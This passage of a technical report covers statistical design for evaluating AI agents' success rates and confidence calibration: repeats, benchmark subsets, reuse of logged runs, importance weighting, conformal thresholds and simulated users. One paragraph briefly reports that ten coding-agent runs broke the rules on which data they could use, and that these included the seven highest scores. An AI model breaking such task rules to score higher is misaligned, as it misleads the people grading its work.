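If new tasks are free, running each task five times gives just over a third of the information that the same number of runs on new tasks would give. At $10 per task, the best number of repeats is 2.4, but anything from one to five does about equally well. At $100 per task, the best number is 7.6, and most of the benefit comes from the first three repeats. The airline needs only a rough estimate of B and W, because designs near the best one do almost as well. An airline can often get tasks cheaply from its own customer requests, and then running each task once is close to the best design.

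For the signed gap, B and W have to be calculated from confidence minus label instead of the label alone, which can change the answer. If the agent states 95% on seat changes and 40% on group refunds, and those are its true success rates, its gap averages zero on every task, so B is zero and a repeat is as good as a new task. If it instead states 90% on everything, B is the same as for its success rate. Most agents' confidence follows difficulty only weakly, so the table is a reasonable guide for the signed gap too.

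### When repeats are needed anyway

Sometimes the question is about a fixed set of tasks. A company may want to know whether a new version of its agent does better on a particular benchmark, and it can't add tasks without changing the benchmark. B then drops out of the variance, leaving only the chance variation between runs of the same task.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured that chance on SWE-bench Verified. They tested 12 agents, one for each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and manages its conversation, and temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next word. Each agent made ten passes over all 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst success rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

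Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model deterministic, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. In one example, two runs of the same model on the same task produced identical text for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

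Their power calculation uses the standard formula for comparing two averages:

passes per agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between passes / difference to detect)²

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability at the 5% level takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. The paper calls each pass a "run", but nine passes are 4,500 runs as this report uses the word. At the 45 cents per run that Asgari and colleagues' figures imply, comparing two agents costs about $4,050 for a 2-point difference and $16,200 for a 1-point difference. The number of passes also depends on the agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes eight passes at the smallest standard deviation observed, 0.7 points, and 51 at the largest, 1.8 points. Each standard deviation comes from only ten passes, so it is uncertain by about a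 quarter.

Nine passes can show that one agent is better on these 500 problems, but not that it is better at fixing software in general. The hierarchical framework's comparison of the Qwen model before and after further training makes these two kinds of claim easy to confuse. On 104 banking tasks, the success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, and the paper gives the gain a standard error of 1.2 points, which is what random variation between the 20 runs per task would produce by itself. The gain varied widely between tasks, with 69 improving and 28 getting worse, so the standard error for new banking tasks must be larger.

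A team may also care about only one task that it will repeat many times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this case by giving each agent a working program to improve, one that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the AUROC of the finished program's predictions on a million flights the agent never saw, so it measures the program's quality, not the agent's confidence. Six combinations of agent and model ran 52 times each. The median standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst of the six averages. With three runs each, the weaker of two combinations that used the same model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

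They then ran three of the agents with a larger model, which raised the score by 0.0091. By the same formula, detecting that gain takes 21 runs per model. Telling two agents apart takes 39 runs per agent with the larger model and 113 with the smaller one. These counts are probably too low because the researchers used the widest gap between agents they observed. They point out that a planned comparison should use the smallest difference that would change the decision.

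Even 113 runs of each agent would cost only $18 to $420 in total at the two list prices, so precision on one task is fairly cheap. But it gives little information about other tasks. When tested on flights from the following year, the finished programs kept only a third of their improvement. Labeling the runs also took more care than automatic scoring provides, because ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

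Measuring reliability from run to run also requires repeats. Two agents can both succeed 70% of the time even if one always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 70% chance on every task. A single run per task can't distinguish them, but over five attempts the first agent succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks and the second on only about 17%. A confidence score that identifies hard tasks could predict all of the first agent's failures in advance, but only evidence from the run itself can separate the second agent's successes from its failures.

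The usual measure of this reliability is pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested succeeded in 34.4% of its runs, but it succeeded in all of five attempts on only 15.5% of tasks and in at least one of five on 52.9%. Estimating pass^k takes at least k runs per task. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a task, that method gives 0.8² = 0.64 for k = 2. The unbiased estimate is the fraction of pairs of runs in which both succeeded, which is 6 of 10, or 0.60.

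### What more tasks cannot fix

Adding tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from tasks. If the claim is about a model rather than one finished agent, the scaffold also adds variance, because a model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated this variance from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The data cover 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, but each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

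They measure the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / number of scaffolds)

V_model is the variance between models, and V_interaction is the variance from scaffolds suiting some models better than others. If the two are equal, the reliability of model rankings cannot exceed 0.67 with two scaffolds or 0.80 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, with the scaffolds in their data, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise this reliability by at most 0.097. Rankings of finished agents, each a model with its scaffold, were already reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994.

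For ranking models across many kinds of work, drawing tasks from more benchmarks helped more than adding tasks. The projected reliability was 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks was spread over nine. Allocating runs this way could cut the cost by up to a projected 83%. These figures are for success rates, and the variance components may differ for calibration, but the same reasoning applies. An airline testing its own agent can ignore other scaffolds, while a researcher who wants to call a model overconfident should test it in several.

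### Running only part of a benchmark

An evaluator who can't afford a full pass can run a subset of the tasks. Asgari and colleagues compared 14 ways to choose one, using existing results on ten benchmarks with 12 to 101 agents each. None of the 14 requires running the agent first. One of the best for estimating the success rate, called Category Partition, works as follows:

1. Sort the tasks into categories by features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it contains an error message.
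2. Order the tasks in each category from longest to shortest.
3. Take one task from each category in turn until the budget runs out.

With a fifth of the tasks, this method had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it chose 100 of the 500 tasks, which cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a success rate 0.8 points from the rate on all 500. The airline should not expect a result this good. A random sample of 100 tasks would typically be off by about three points but would land within 0.8 points about one time in six, so one close result is weak evidence for the method compared with the median errors across agents.

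A different method had a language model rate the difficulty of each task and ran the hardest ones first. Of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it chose, 53.0% ended in failure, compared with 27.4% in a random sample. Measuring an AUROC requires failures, but the extra ones improve its precision only slightly. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, the interval for an AUROC of 0.7 is about ±0.10 with 53 failures in 100 runs and ±0.12 with 27. The selected tasks also no longer represent the benchmark. An agent that states 73% confidence on every task would be calibrated on the whole benchmark but appear overconfident by 26 points on the hard subset.

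Subsets chosen to rank agents have the same problem. Tasks that every agent solves, or that none does, don't help to rank them, so one approach that Asgari and colleagues use as a baseline keeps the tasks that about half of the other agents solve. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks that all agents solve, 10 that none solves and 40 in between. Agent A solves 30 of the 40 and agent B solves 20, so their full success rates are 80% and 70%. On the 40 middle tasks they score 75% and 50%. The order is the same and the gap is easier to see. The effect on B's confidence depends on how B states it:

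| Agent B's confidence | Measure | All 100 tasks | 40 middle tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every task | Signed gap | 0 | +0.20 |
| 0.95 on easy, 0.50 on middle and 0.05 on impossible tasks | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the subset makes a calibrated agent look overconfident. In the second row, the subset removes exactly the tasks that the score separates, so a useful score looks worthless.

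An evaluator can oversample hard tasks and still get a valid estimate by drawing tasks at random within each difficulty group and weighting the results by that group's share of real requests. Suppose 30% of an airline's requests are difficult and succeed half the time, and the other 70% succeed 78.6% of the time. A sample of 50 difficult and 50 ordinary requests has a success rate of 64%, but weighting the two groups by 0.3 and 0.7 gives the true 70%. The same weights work for the signed gap, the Brier score and the success rate in each ECE bin. Weighting can't correct a sample that leaves out the easy tasks entirely.

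Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asked how much of a benchmark an evaluator has to run to reach the same conclusion about which of two agents is better. He replayed completed public results in random order, using a rule that could leave a comparison undecided. A share of the tasks counted as enough if it met three conditions:

- At most 5% of the conclusions in either direction were wrong.
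- At most 5% came before the tasks covered every group, such as every software project, in roughly the right proportion.
- At most 25% of comparisons stayed undecided.

The share of tasks needed was 15% for AppWorld (everyday personal tasks, such as shopping and payments, in simulated apps), 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems, even 95% was not enough. With a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, the rule was rarely wrong but left 94% of the comparisons undecided.

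Part of the difference comes from the coverage condition rather than the agents. SWE-bench Verified needed 90% whether one agent had to be ahead by any margin, by 5 points or by 10, although larger margins should be easier to settle. SWE-bench Lite needed only 75% once the condition required one fewer task per project. The tau-bench result rests on only four agents, but it shows a risk in running the cheapest tasks first to save money. The cheapest quarter of tasks used only 11.5% of the cost, but it always missed part of the required mix of domains and led to wrong conclusions about several pairs of agents.

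Reaching the same decision between two agents as the full benchmark also takes less data than measuring calibration. Fifteen percent of AppWorld is 88 tasks, and with 88 runs and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated agent has an average ECE of about 0.12. Cutting SWE-bench Verified from 500 tasks to 100 saves $178 but raises a calibrated agent's expected ECE from about 0.05 to 0.12, even if the subset closely matches the full benchmark.

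### Confidence scores that need extra runs

Some confidence scores require repeats to compute. The consistency scores that Bouchard and Chauhan tested compare each run with three extra runs of the same task, so a scored run costs four times as much. Using a language model to judge whether the runs reached the same outcome added only $0.002 per task. The table compares the cost and quality of the types of score they tested.

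| Type of score | Extra cost per scored run | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the agent's own words | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | One model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between the actions taken | Three runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three runs and six checks by a small model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement judged by a model | Three runs and three model calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

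Each average uses the best score of its type for each combination of model and task set, which favours types with more variants. Even so, comparing the actions of four runs beat a single self-assessment by only 0.014 on average.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on what a run and a staff check cost. Suppose the airline handles 1,000 requests, 700 of them correctly, and sets its threshold to let through 10% of failures. If the scores for successes and failures are normally distributed with equal spread, raising the AUROC from 0.691 to 0.705 lets about 14 more correct bookings through without a check. At 8 cents a run, the 3,000 extra runs cost $240, or about $18 for each check avoided. At $1.86 a run, they cost $5,580, or about $410 per check. If the consistency score raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80, it would avoid about 118 checks. Each would cost about $47 at the higher run price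 but only $2 at the lower one, which could make the extra runs worthwhile for a cheap agent.

The average combines very different results from different kinds of task. On the airline tasks, the consistency scores did better, but mostly by margins that chance could explain. On the tool-use tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, self-assessment had AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.85, while agreement between actions or whole runs reached about 0.71 to 0.77 for four of the five models. An airline therefore has to compare the scores on its own tasks. Detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.80 takes about 500 tasks if the two scores' errors are uncorrelated. With four runs per task, that is 2,000 runs, or $3,720 at the higher price.

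Consistency scores can be unreliable when an agent nearly always fails. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4o mini succeeded only 11% of the time, so most of the judge's comparisons were between two failures. The score that relied on the judge had an AUROC of 0.342, worse than chance. Consistency scores also require an environment that can be copied. The airline can't change a customer's real booking four times to see whether the runs agree.

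Cheaper substitutes worked less well. Bouchard and Chauhan tried keeping the record of a run fixed and resampling only the agent's next action, which avoids the extra runs. On the airline tasks, this gave an AUROC of at most 0.588. Word probabilities are free when the provider supplies them, but how well they work depends heavily on how the evaluator combines them across steps. For one model on the telecom tasks, the same score had an AUROC of 0.725 with one way of combining the steps and 0.228 with another. Finding out which way works takes labelled runs, which cost money.

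The extra runs add no cost if the airline already needs them, for instance to estimate pass^k. With four runs of each task, every run can be scored by its agreement with the other three, which gives four scored runs per task instead of one. Runs of the same task aren't independent, so if B is 48% of the variance, the four labels carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. So 100 tasks with four runs each give the airline a consistency score, an estimate of reliability, and about as much information about the success rate as 164 independent runs.

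## When can logged runs or another agent's runs replace new ones?

Reusing a saved run costs almost nothing. An airline with 300 labelled runs of its current agent can test a new confidence score on all of them without running the agent again. Runs by an earlier version or another agent are much less useful because the agent being tested would have acted differently. Over 30 steps, a modest difference in behaviour can leave 300 such runs about as informative as 17 runs of the agent being tested. Other agents' results still show which tasks are hard, which makes a small number of new runs more informative.

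### Scoring saved runs again

A confidence score can be tested on saved runs if computing it during those runs would not have changed what the agent did. For example, a second model that judges a run by reading its finished record can be tested on the 300 saved runs. A score that the agent reads while it works can't be tested this way. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues couldn't have tested their method on runs made without it, because their agent reconsiders a step when its confidence is low. Even asking the agent for its confidence as a percentage at every step can change its later actions if the answers stay in its conversation. The evaluator can avoid this by asking in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy.

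| Confidence score | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| A second model's opinion of the run | The full text, including tool results |
| The agent's own estimate after its last action | The full text and instructions, with the same model version still available |
| Probabilities of the agent's own words | The probabilities, or the exact tokens and a model that the evaluator can run |
| Signals in the model's internal activations | The exact tokens and a model with public weights |
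| Agreement between runs | Several runs of each task |

The log should also record the model version, the sampling settings, the tool versions and the reason each run stopped. Zhang, Xiong and Wu chose models that return word probabilities. An airline whose model returns them should save them during the run, because it usually can't recover them from a closed model later. For agents whose internal signals aren't available, *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) studies how to predict failure from the observable part of the run.

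With an open model, the evaluator can feed the saved text through the model again, but needs the exact tokens to reproduce what the model read. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* used a collection that stores the tokens, which avoided having to reconstruct how the software had formatted each conversation. Because of limited memory, it still left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens for one model, which cut the number of tasks with both successes and failures from 203 to 142.

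Saved runs also make it easy to use information that a live score wouldn't have. The same researchers rebuilt a published failure predictor and tested it a quarter of the way through each run, where its AUROC was 0.630. At a fixed step that covered about as much of the run, its AUROC was 0.566. Much of the difference comes from the run's final length, which is needed to find the quarter point and had an AUROC of 0.614 on its own. The evaluator should therefore test at a fixed step number here too.

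Saved runs can also test a rule for stopping the agent early, because a stopped run is the beginning of a complete one. When researchers replayed runs with a fixed token budget, adding their predictor to a policy that chose which tasks to attempt didn't increase the number of tasks solved. To help, the predictor would have needed a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 after five steps, but early predictors reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

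Reusing runs doesn't add labels. If the airline has 300 runs and wants to try 20 scores, it should compare them on 200 runs and save the other 100 for a final test of the best score.

### Weighting the runs of an earlier version

Suppose the airline changes its agent's instructions and wants to use the old version's runs to estimate how the new version will do. Importance weighting gives more weight to the runs that the new version is more likely to produce. It works as follows:

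1. For each step of a saved run, find the probability with which the old agent chose its action.
2. Give the new agent the same history and find the probability that it would choose that action.
3. Divide the second probability by the first.
4. Multiply these ratios over all steps to get the run's weight, w.
5. Average the labels using the weights: Σ(w × label) / Σw.

The probabilities of the customer's replies and the database's responses cancel out of the weight, because they depend on what the agent did and not on which agent did it. For the signed gap, the airline averages confidence minus label in the same way, using the confidence the new agent would state after reading the saved run.

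In a simple case, an agent makes one decision per run, offering either a refund or a voucher. In 100 saved runs, the old agent offered a refund 50 times, with 40 successes, and a voucher 50 times, with 30 successes. The new version offers a refund 80% of the time. Refund runs get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and voucher runs 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so its estimated success rate is (1.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 30)/100 = 76%, compared with 70% for the old agent.

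Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size here is 100²/136, or about 74 runs. If the weights are only weakly related to the outcomes, the weighted average has roughly the same variance as a plain average over 74 ordinary runs. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives the range of the effective sample size as 1, when one run has all the weight, to the full number of runs, when all weights are equal.

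The weights average 1 over many saved runs, so the effective sample size is about the number of runs divided by the mean squared weight. Suppose each step multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.1, regardless of earlier steps. This happens if the old agent chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them 66% and 34% of the time. After 30 steps the mean squared weight is 1.1³⁰, or about 17.4, so 300 saved runs have an effective sample size of about 17. For a 70% success rate, the 95% interval is ±22 points, compared with ±5 for 300 new runs. The table shows the effective size of 300 saved runs for other cases.

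| Mean squared weight per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 272 | 223 | 182 |
| 1.05 | 184 | 69 | 26 |
| 1.10 | 116 | 17 | 3 |
| 1.20 | 48 | 1 | 1 |

A value of 1.01 corresponds to raising the probability of one of two actions from 50% to 55%. Importance weighting is therefore practical when runs are short or the new version differs in only one or two decisions.

The effective sample size can also be large when the log is missing important runs. If the log contains none of the runs that the new agent typically produces, all the saved runs may have similar tiny weights, which makes the effective sample size large. The airline should also check that the unadjusted weights average about 1. If the average is far below 1, the log is missing important runs.

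### What happens with language models

Real differences between agents are often much larger than in this example. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) calculated weights for 500 recorded courses of treatment. The effective sample size was 2.1 for a base language model and 1.9 for a version with value-guided selection. For the base model, one patient had 63% of the total weight, even with the ratio at each step capped at 20, a cap that affected 89% of the steps. The paper's own estimate came from a model fitted to the records, so it depends on how well that model predicts unobserved outcomes, not on these weights.

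Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested the method on language-model agents that answered questions, shopped online or acted in simulated environments. They made five progressively worse versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, then checked whether estimates from another agent's saved runs ranked them correctly. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Plain importance weighting had an average rank correlation of −0.61 with the true order, where 1 is perfect, so it tended to reverse the order. Dividing by the sum of the weights raised the average to 0.48, but the correlation was zero in both tests in the simulated household. The researchers attribute the high values elsewhere to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent.

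Their alternative is to run the new agent in a learned simulator of the environment. The simulator's rankings of agent versions had an average correlation of 0.82 with the real rankings. But most of the tests ranked only five versions, and a random ordering of five items has a 1 in 24 chance of a correlation of at least 0.9 with the correct order. The test also measures only ranking, as the researchers acknowledge. A calibration study needs the actual success rate, which a simulator can get wrong even when it ranks the agents correctly.

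Importance weighting is usually impossible with closed models. The method needs the probability that the old agent and the new agent each assign to every logged action, including text the new agent didn't write. Commercial interfaces often return probabilities only for text the model has just written, or none at all. Liu and colleagues also mention deleted model versions and hidden tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, as obstacles. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the probability of an action is unknown because it depends on that reasoning.

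A workaround is to reduce the agent's behaviour to a few choices and estimate their probabilities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this with 23 sessions, describing each turn by the tool and conversational style the agent chose. Hardly any weights had to be capped at 50. But the estimated probabilities for tool choice had an ECE of 0.157, and errors in them carry over to the weights. The study also evaluated individual turns rather than whole conversations. This avoids multiplying weights over many steps, but a calibration study needs the outcome of the whole run.

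No number of logged runs helps with actions the old agent never took. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) therefore combines logs with a few new runs aimed at situations that the new agent meets often but the logs rarely contain. Suppose the old agent offered a voucher in 1% of runs and the new one does so in 20%, with no other difference. The 300 logged runs are then about as informative as 65 runs of the new agent. Adding 30 ordinary runs of the new agent raises this to about 155, while adding 30 runs in which the evaluator makes it offer a voucher raises it to about 297. Li and colleagues tested their method on small simulated worlds and driving records, but not on language-model agents, whose possible situations are much harder to list.

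It can also be better to run the new agent and save money on labelling instead. At 8 cents per run and $10 per human label, repeating 300 runs costs $24 and labelling them costs $3,000. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes cheap text generation and expensive grading as typical for language models.

### Conformal thresholds from weighted runs

Weights can also adapt a conformal threshold to new conditions. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced the method in 2019 for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the outcome for a given input doesn't. For the airline's screen, which limits how many failing runs get through, it has four steps:

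1. Give each failing run in the log a weight, equal to how much more common its kind of request is now than it was then.
2. Give the new run a weight in the same way.
3. Sort the logged scores from lowest to highest and add up their weights until the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total, including the new run's weight.
4. Use the score at that point as the threshold. If the sum never reaches the required share, accept nothing.

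Suppose refunds have grown from 20% to 40% of requests, so refunds have a weight of 2 and other requests 0.75. Of 50 failing runs in the log, 20 were refunds, so the weights add up to 62.5. A new refund brings the total to 64.5, and with α = 0.1, the logged runs above the threshold can have a total weight of at most 4.45. That allows two refunds or five other requests, whereas the ordinary method allows four runs of any kind. Correcting for the change reduces the effective sample size only from 50 failing runs to 40.

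The limit of 10% holds on average only if the weights are exact. If they are estimated and scaled to average 1, the share of failures that the threshold stops can fall short of 90% by up to half the average error in the weights. The airline can count refunds fairly accurately, but the weights for a new version of its agent are much harder to estimate and vary far more. If 300 saved runs contain 90 failures and the mean squared weight is 17.4, those failures give about as much information as five equally weighted ones, fewer than the nine that the ordinary method needs for a 10% limit.

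Weighting logged runs by request type doesn't help if the agent now handles refunds differently. The weights correct the share of refunds, but the result is valid only if refunds still fail as often as before and with the same confidence scores.

### Other agents' results as a measure of difficulty

Another agent's outcomes show which tasks are hard, though they can't serve as labels for the airline's agent. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, two models each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times, and their per-task success rates had a correlation of 0.863.

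An evaluator who can afford only 100 of the 500 tasks can use this to correct for an easy or hard sample. Suppose the other agent succeeds on 70% of all the tasks but on 75% of the 100 chosen ones. The sample is then probably a little easy for the new agent too. The corrected estimate is

new agent's success rate on the sample − b × (0.75 − 0.70)

where b is the slope of a line fitted to the new agent's labels and the other agent's success rate on each task. If b is 0.8, the evaluator subtracts four points. With a correlation of 0.863 and 48% of the variance coming from differences between tasks, this makes 100 runs about as informative as 156. If the share is 70%, they are worth about 209. The evaluator can also use the other agent's results to sort tasks into difficulty groups before sampling from each. In both cases a poor guide mostly costs precision, because the labels still come from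 the new agent.

The gain is smaller for the signed gap if the agent's confidence already follows task difficulty, because less of the gap's variance then comes from the tasks. Results from other agents can also be misleading. In one replay, a policy that started with results from Llama-3 models chose which tasks a stronger coding model should attempt. With a budget of two million tokens, the model solved 46 tasks, compared with 52 when the policy started with no information.

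A confidence score should also beat a prediction based on task difficulty alone. On a collection of runs by 17 models, predicting each run's outcome from the same model's other attempts at that task gave an AUROC of 0.894. Reading the run itself gave 0.726, and combining the two gave 0.923. So if an agent repeats tasks, its earlier results may predict the outcome of the next attempt better than reading that attempt would. Most customers' requests are new, though, so the airline would have to rely on results from similar requests.

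Using other agents to select a small set of tasks is riskier, because a set that ranks agents correctly can still give the wrong signed gap, as in the earlier example with 40 middle tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that reduced task sets preserve agents' rankings better than their scores when the scaffold changes or time passes.

### Calibrators trained on another agent

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested whether a failure predictor trained on one agent's runs works on another's. They generated 50 runs per task with each of three models on customer service, tool use and medical diagnosis. Their predictor turns the actions and responses of a run into a list of numbers and compares it with the average lists for successful and failed runs of the same task. It learns during training which differences matter. The table gives the AUROC on unseen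 tasks, averaged over the three benchmarks, for predictors trained on different models' runs.

| Training runs came from | Tested on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested on Qwen3-80B | Tested on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| One other model (average of two) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Both other models | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

A predictor trained on runs from two other models scored only about 0.02 to 0.03 worse than one trained on the tested model's own runs. Moving to a different benchmark worked much worse, no better than using an untrained predictor.

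The airline would still have to collect labels, because the predictor needs labelled runs of each new task, four successes and four failures in this test. At a 70% success rate, it takes about 13 runs to see four failures. Gill and colleagues also dropped tasks on which the first ten runs all had the same outcome. They report how well the predictor ranks runs, but not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

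The labelled comparison runs are probably a large part of why these AUROCs are higher than those of other predictors. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, predictors without labelled runs of the same task separated successes from failures within a task with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.66, even after reading complete runs. This within-task AUROC also tended to be lower for better models, falling from 0.83 for the weakest of the 17 to below 0.5 for the two strongest. A predictor that works well on an old agent's logs may therefore work poorly on its successor's.

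There is less evidence on whether probabilities transfer between agents. Zhang, Xiong and Wu fitted calibrators for several models, but they tested transfer between benchmarks, not between agents. The probabilities are likely to be off whenever the success rate changes. If the old agent succeeded 70% of the time and the new one succeeds 85% of the time, a calibrator fitted to the old runs may be about 15 points too low on average, even if it ranks the new runs perfectly. As with transfer between benchmarks, a shift fitted to 25 to 50 new runs can correct most of this error.

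### Public collections of runs

Researchers have published large collections of runs, mostly from coding agents. The table lists four described in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. The last column is the share of model-task pairs with at least one success and one failure, which a within-task AUROC requires.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Pairs with both outcomes |
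|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 28% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | 41% and 35% |

The 60,000 coding runs from Bjarnason and colleagues are another collection, and Lin and colleagues released their runs along with the confidence the agents stated during them. Such collections are expensive to reproduce. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs at about $40,000.

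Logged runs are most useful for trying out a study before paying for it. An evaluator can repeatedly draw 100 tasks from a large collection, apply the planned analysis and see how much the result varies. The results describe only the recorded agents and tasks, as Huang notes about his replays of benchmark records.

### Defects of logs

Logs often leave out runs, and the missing runs are rarely a random sample. For example, scoring only completed runs dropped 47% of the WebShop runs from Raghu and colleagues. A run that hit a 30-step limit doesn't show what would have happened with 50 steps. The airline can therefore use old logs to test a lower limit, as long as the agent didn't know the limit, but not a higher one. Runs that end early also distort comparisons between steps. In the SWE-agent collection, about 80,000 runs reached the second step but only 35,554 reached the twentieth, so a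 score may appear to improve at later steps only because it covers a different set of runs.

Some logs contain mostly successes, for example because a team collected them to train another model. Suppose a log contains all 210 successes from 300 runs but only 30 of the 90 failures, chosen at random. The success rate looks like 87.5%, and an agent that correctly states 70% looks underconfident by 17.5 points. Counting each failure three times restores the correct rate. The AUROC needs no correction, though it is less precise with fewer failures. If nobody recorded how many runs were dropped, you can't recover the success rate from the log.

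An airline's own records can have a similar gap. With the threshold from the conformal section, 236 of 1,000 requests go through without a check and staff check the other 764. If only the checked runs get labels, the log shows a success rate of 65% when the true rate is 70%, and it has no labels for the runs the airline trusted most. Staff can fix this by checking a random tenth of the 236 unchecked runs, about 24 extra checks, and counting each of those runs ten times.

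Changes in tools are harder to correct for. If the airline has rewritten its fare rules or its booking system since the log was made, the same action can now lead to a different result, and importance weights don't account for that. One test that uses no model tokens is to send the saved tool calls to a copy of the current system and compare its responses with the logged ones. If many responses differ, the old labels are unreliable.

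Finally, a newer model's training data may include public tasks, or even their solutions. This would inflate its success rate on those tasks, and a calibrator fitted to them would overestimate its chance of success on new requests. Comparing tasks published before and after the model's training data ends can reveal this, but takes many runs. With 50 tasks in each group and a success rate near 70%, the standard error of the difference is about nine points, so only a difference of 18 points or more would be significant. The later tasks may also be harder. Running an older model, trained before either group of tasks appeared, helps check for this, because contamination can't explain a difference in its results.

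## Can simulated users and automated graders stand in for people?

A customer-service agent needs a customer to complete a run, and the run then needs a label. Language models can play the customer and judge the result at a much lower cost than people. This is risky for calibration because using them can shift the success rate by more than the miscalibration the airline is trying to measure. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. If that agent stated 78% confidence on average, it would look calibrated in simulation but be 14 points overconfident with customers. Testing a small number of tasks with people can correct such errors, at least for averages.

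### How a language model plays the customer

Each task in τ-bench comes with a written instruction for the customer. One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but will exchange only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard exists. A second language model receives this instruction, which the agent never sees, and writes the customer's messages until it ends the conversation. The program that assigns the label checks the final database and checks that the agent's replies contained any information the customer needed. τ²-bench works in much the same way, but in its telecom tasks the simulated user can also use tools.

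Simulated users mainly save people's time. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), participants needed 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations, and at that rate 300 runs would take nearly 50 hours. A simulated customer is available at any time, and the airline can repeat the same tasks after every change to its agent. The repeats are not exact, because the simulator words its messages differently each time, and a provider can withdraw the model behind it.

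Simulation also produces rare situations on demand. A conformal threshold for one type of request needs at least nine failures of that type. If group refunds make up 1% of requests and fail 30% of the time, nine failures take about 3,000 real requests but only 30 simulated group refunds. Simulators can be good at finding faults, too. *SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) based simulated customers on a company's customer profiles, product catalogue and help pages, and found up to 33% more agent errors than earlier approaches did.

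### The simulator's mistakes enter the label

A run can fail because the simulated customer gave the wrong order number or forgot half of the request. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who caused each failure.

| Who caused the failure | With people (of 45) | With simulated users (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
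| The customer | 28 | 18 |
| The agent | 11 | 22 |
| Both together | 5 | 1 |
| Something else | 1 | 4 |

The difference in failures caused by users is about two standard errors, so the sample supports the direction better than the size.

Failures caused by the simulated user can make an agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent fails 30 of 100 simulated runs and the simulated user caused 12 of the failures. If the agent's confidence reflects only whether it did what the customer asked, it could correctly average 82%, but only 70% of the runs would be labeled successes, so the agent would look overconfident by 12 points. An airline that wants to predict whether the customer ends up with the right booking should count such failures, because real customers make mistakes too. But their mistakes are different and probably occur at a different rate, so a recalibration fitted to simulated users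 may be wrong for real customers.

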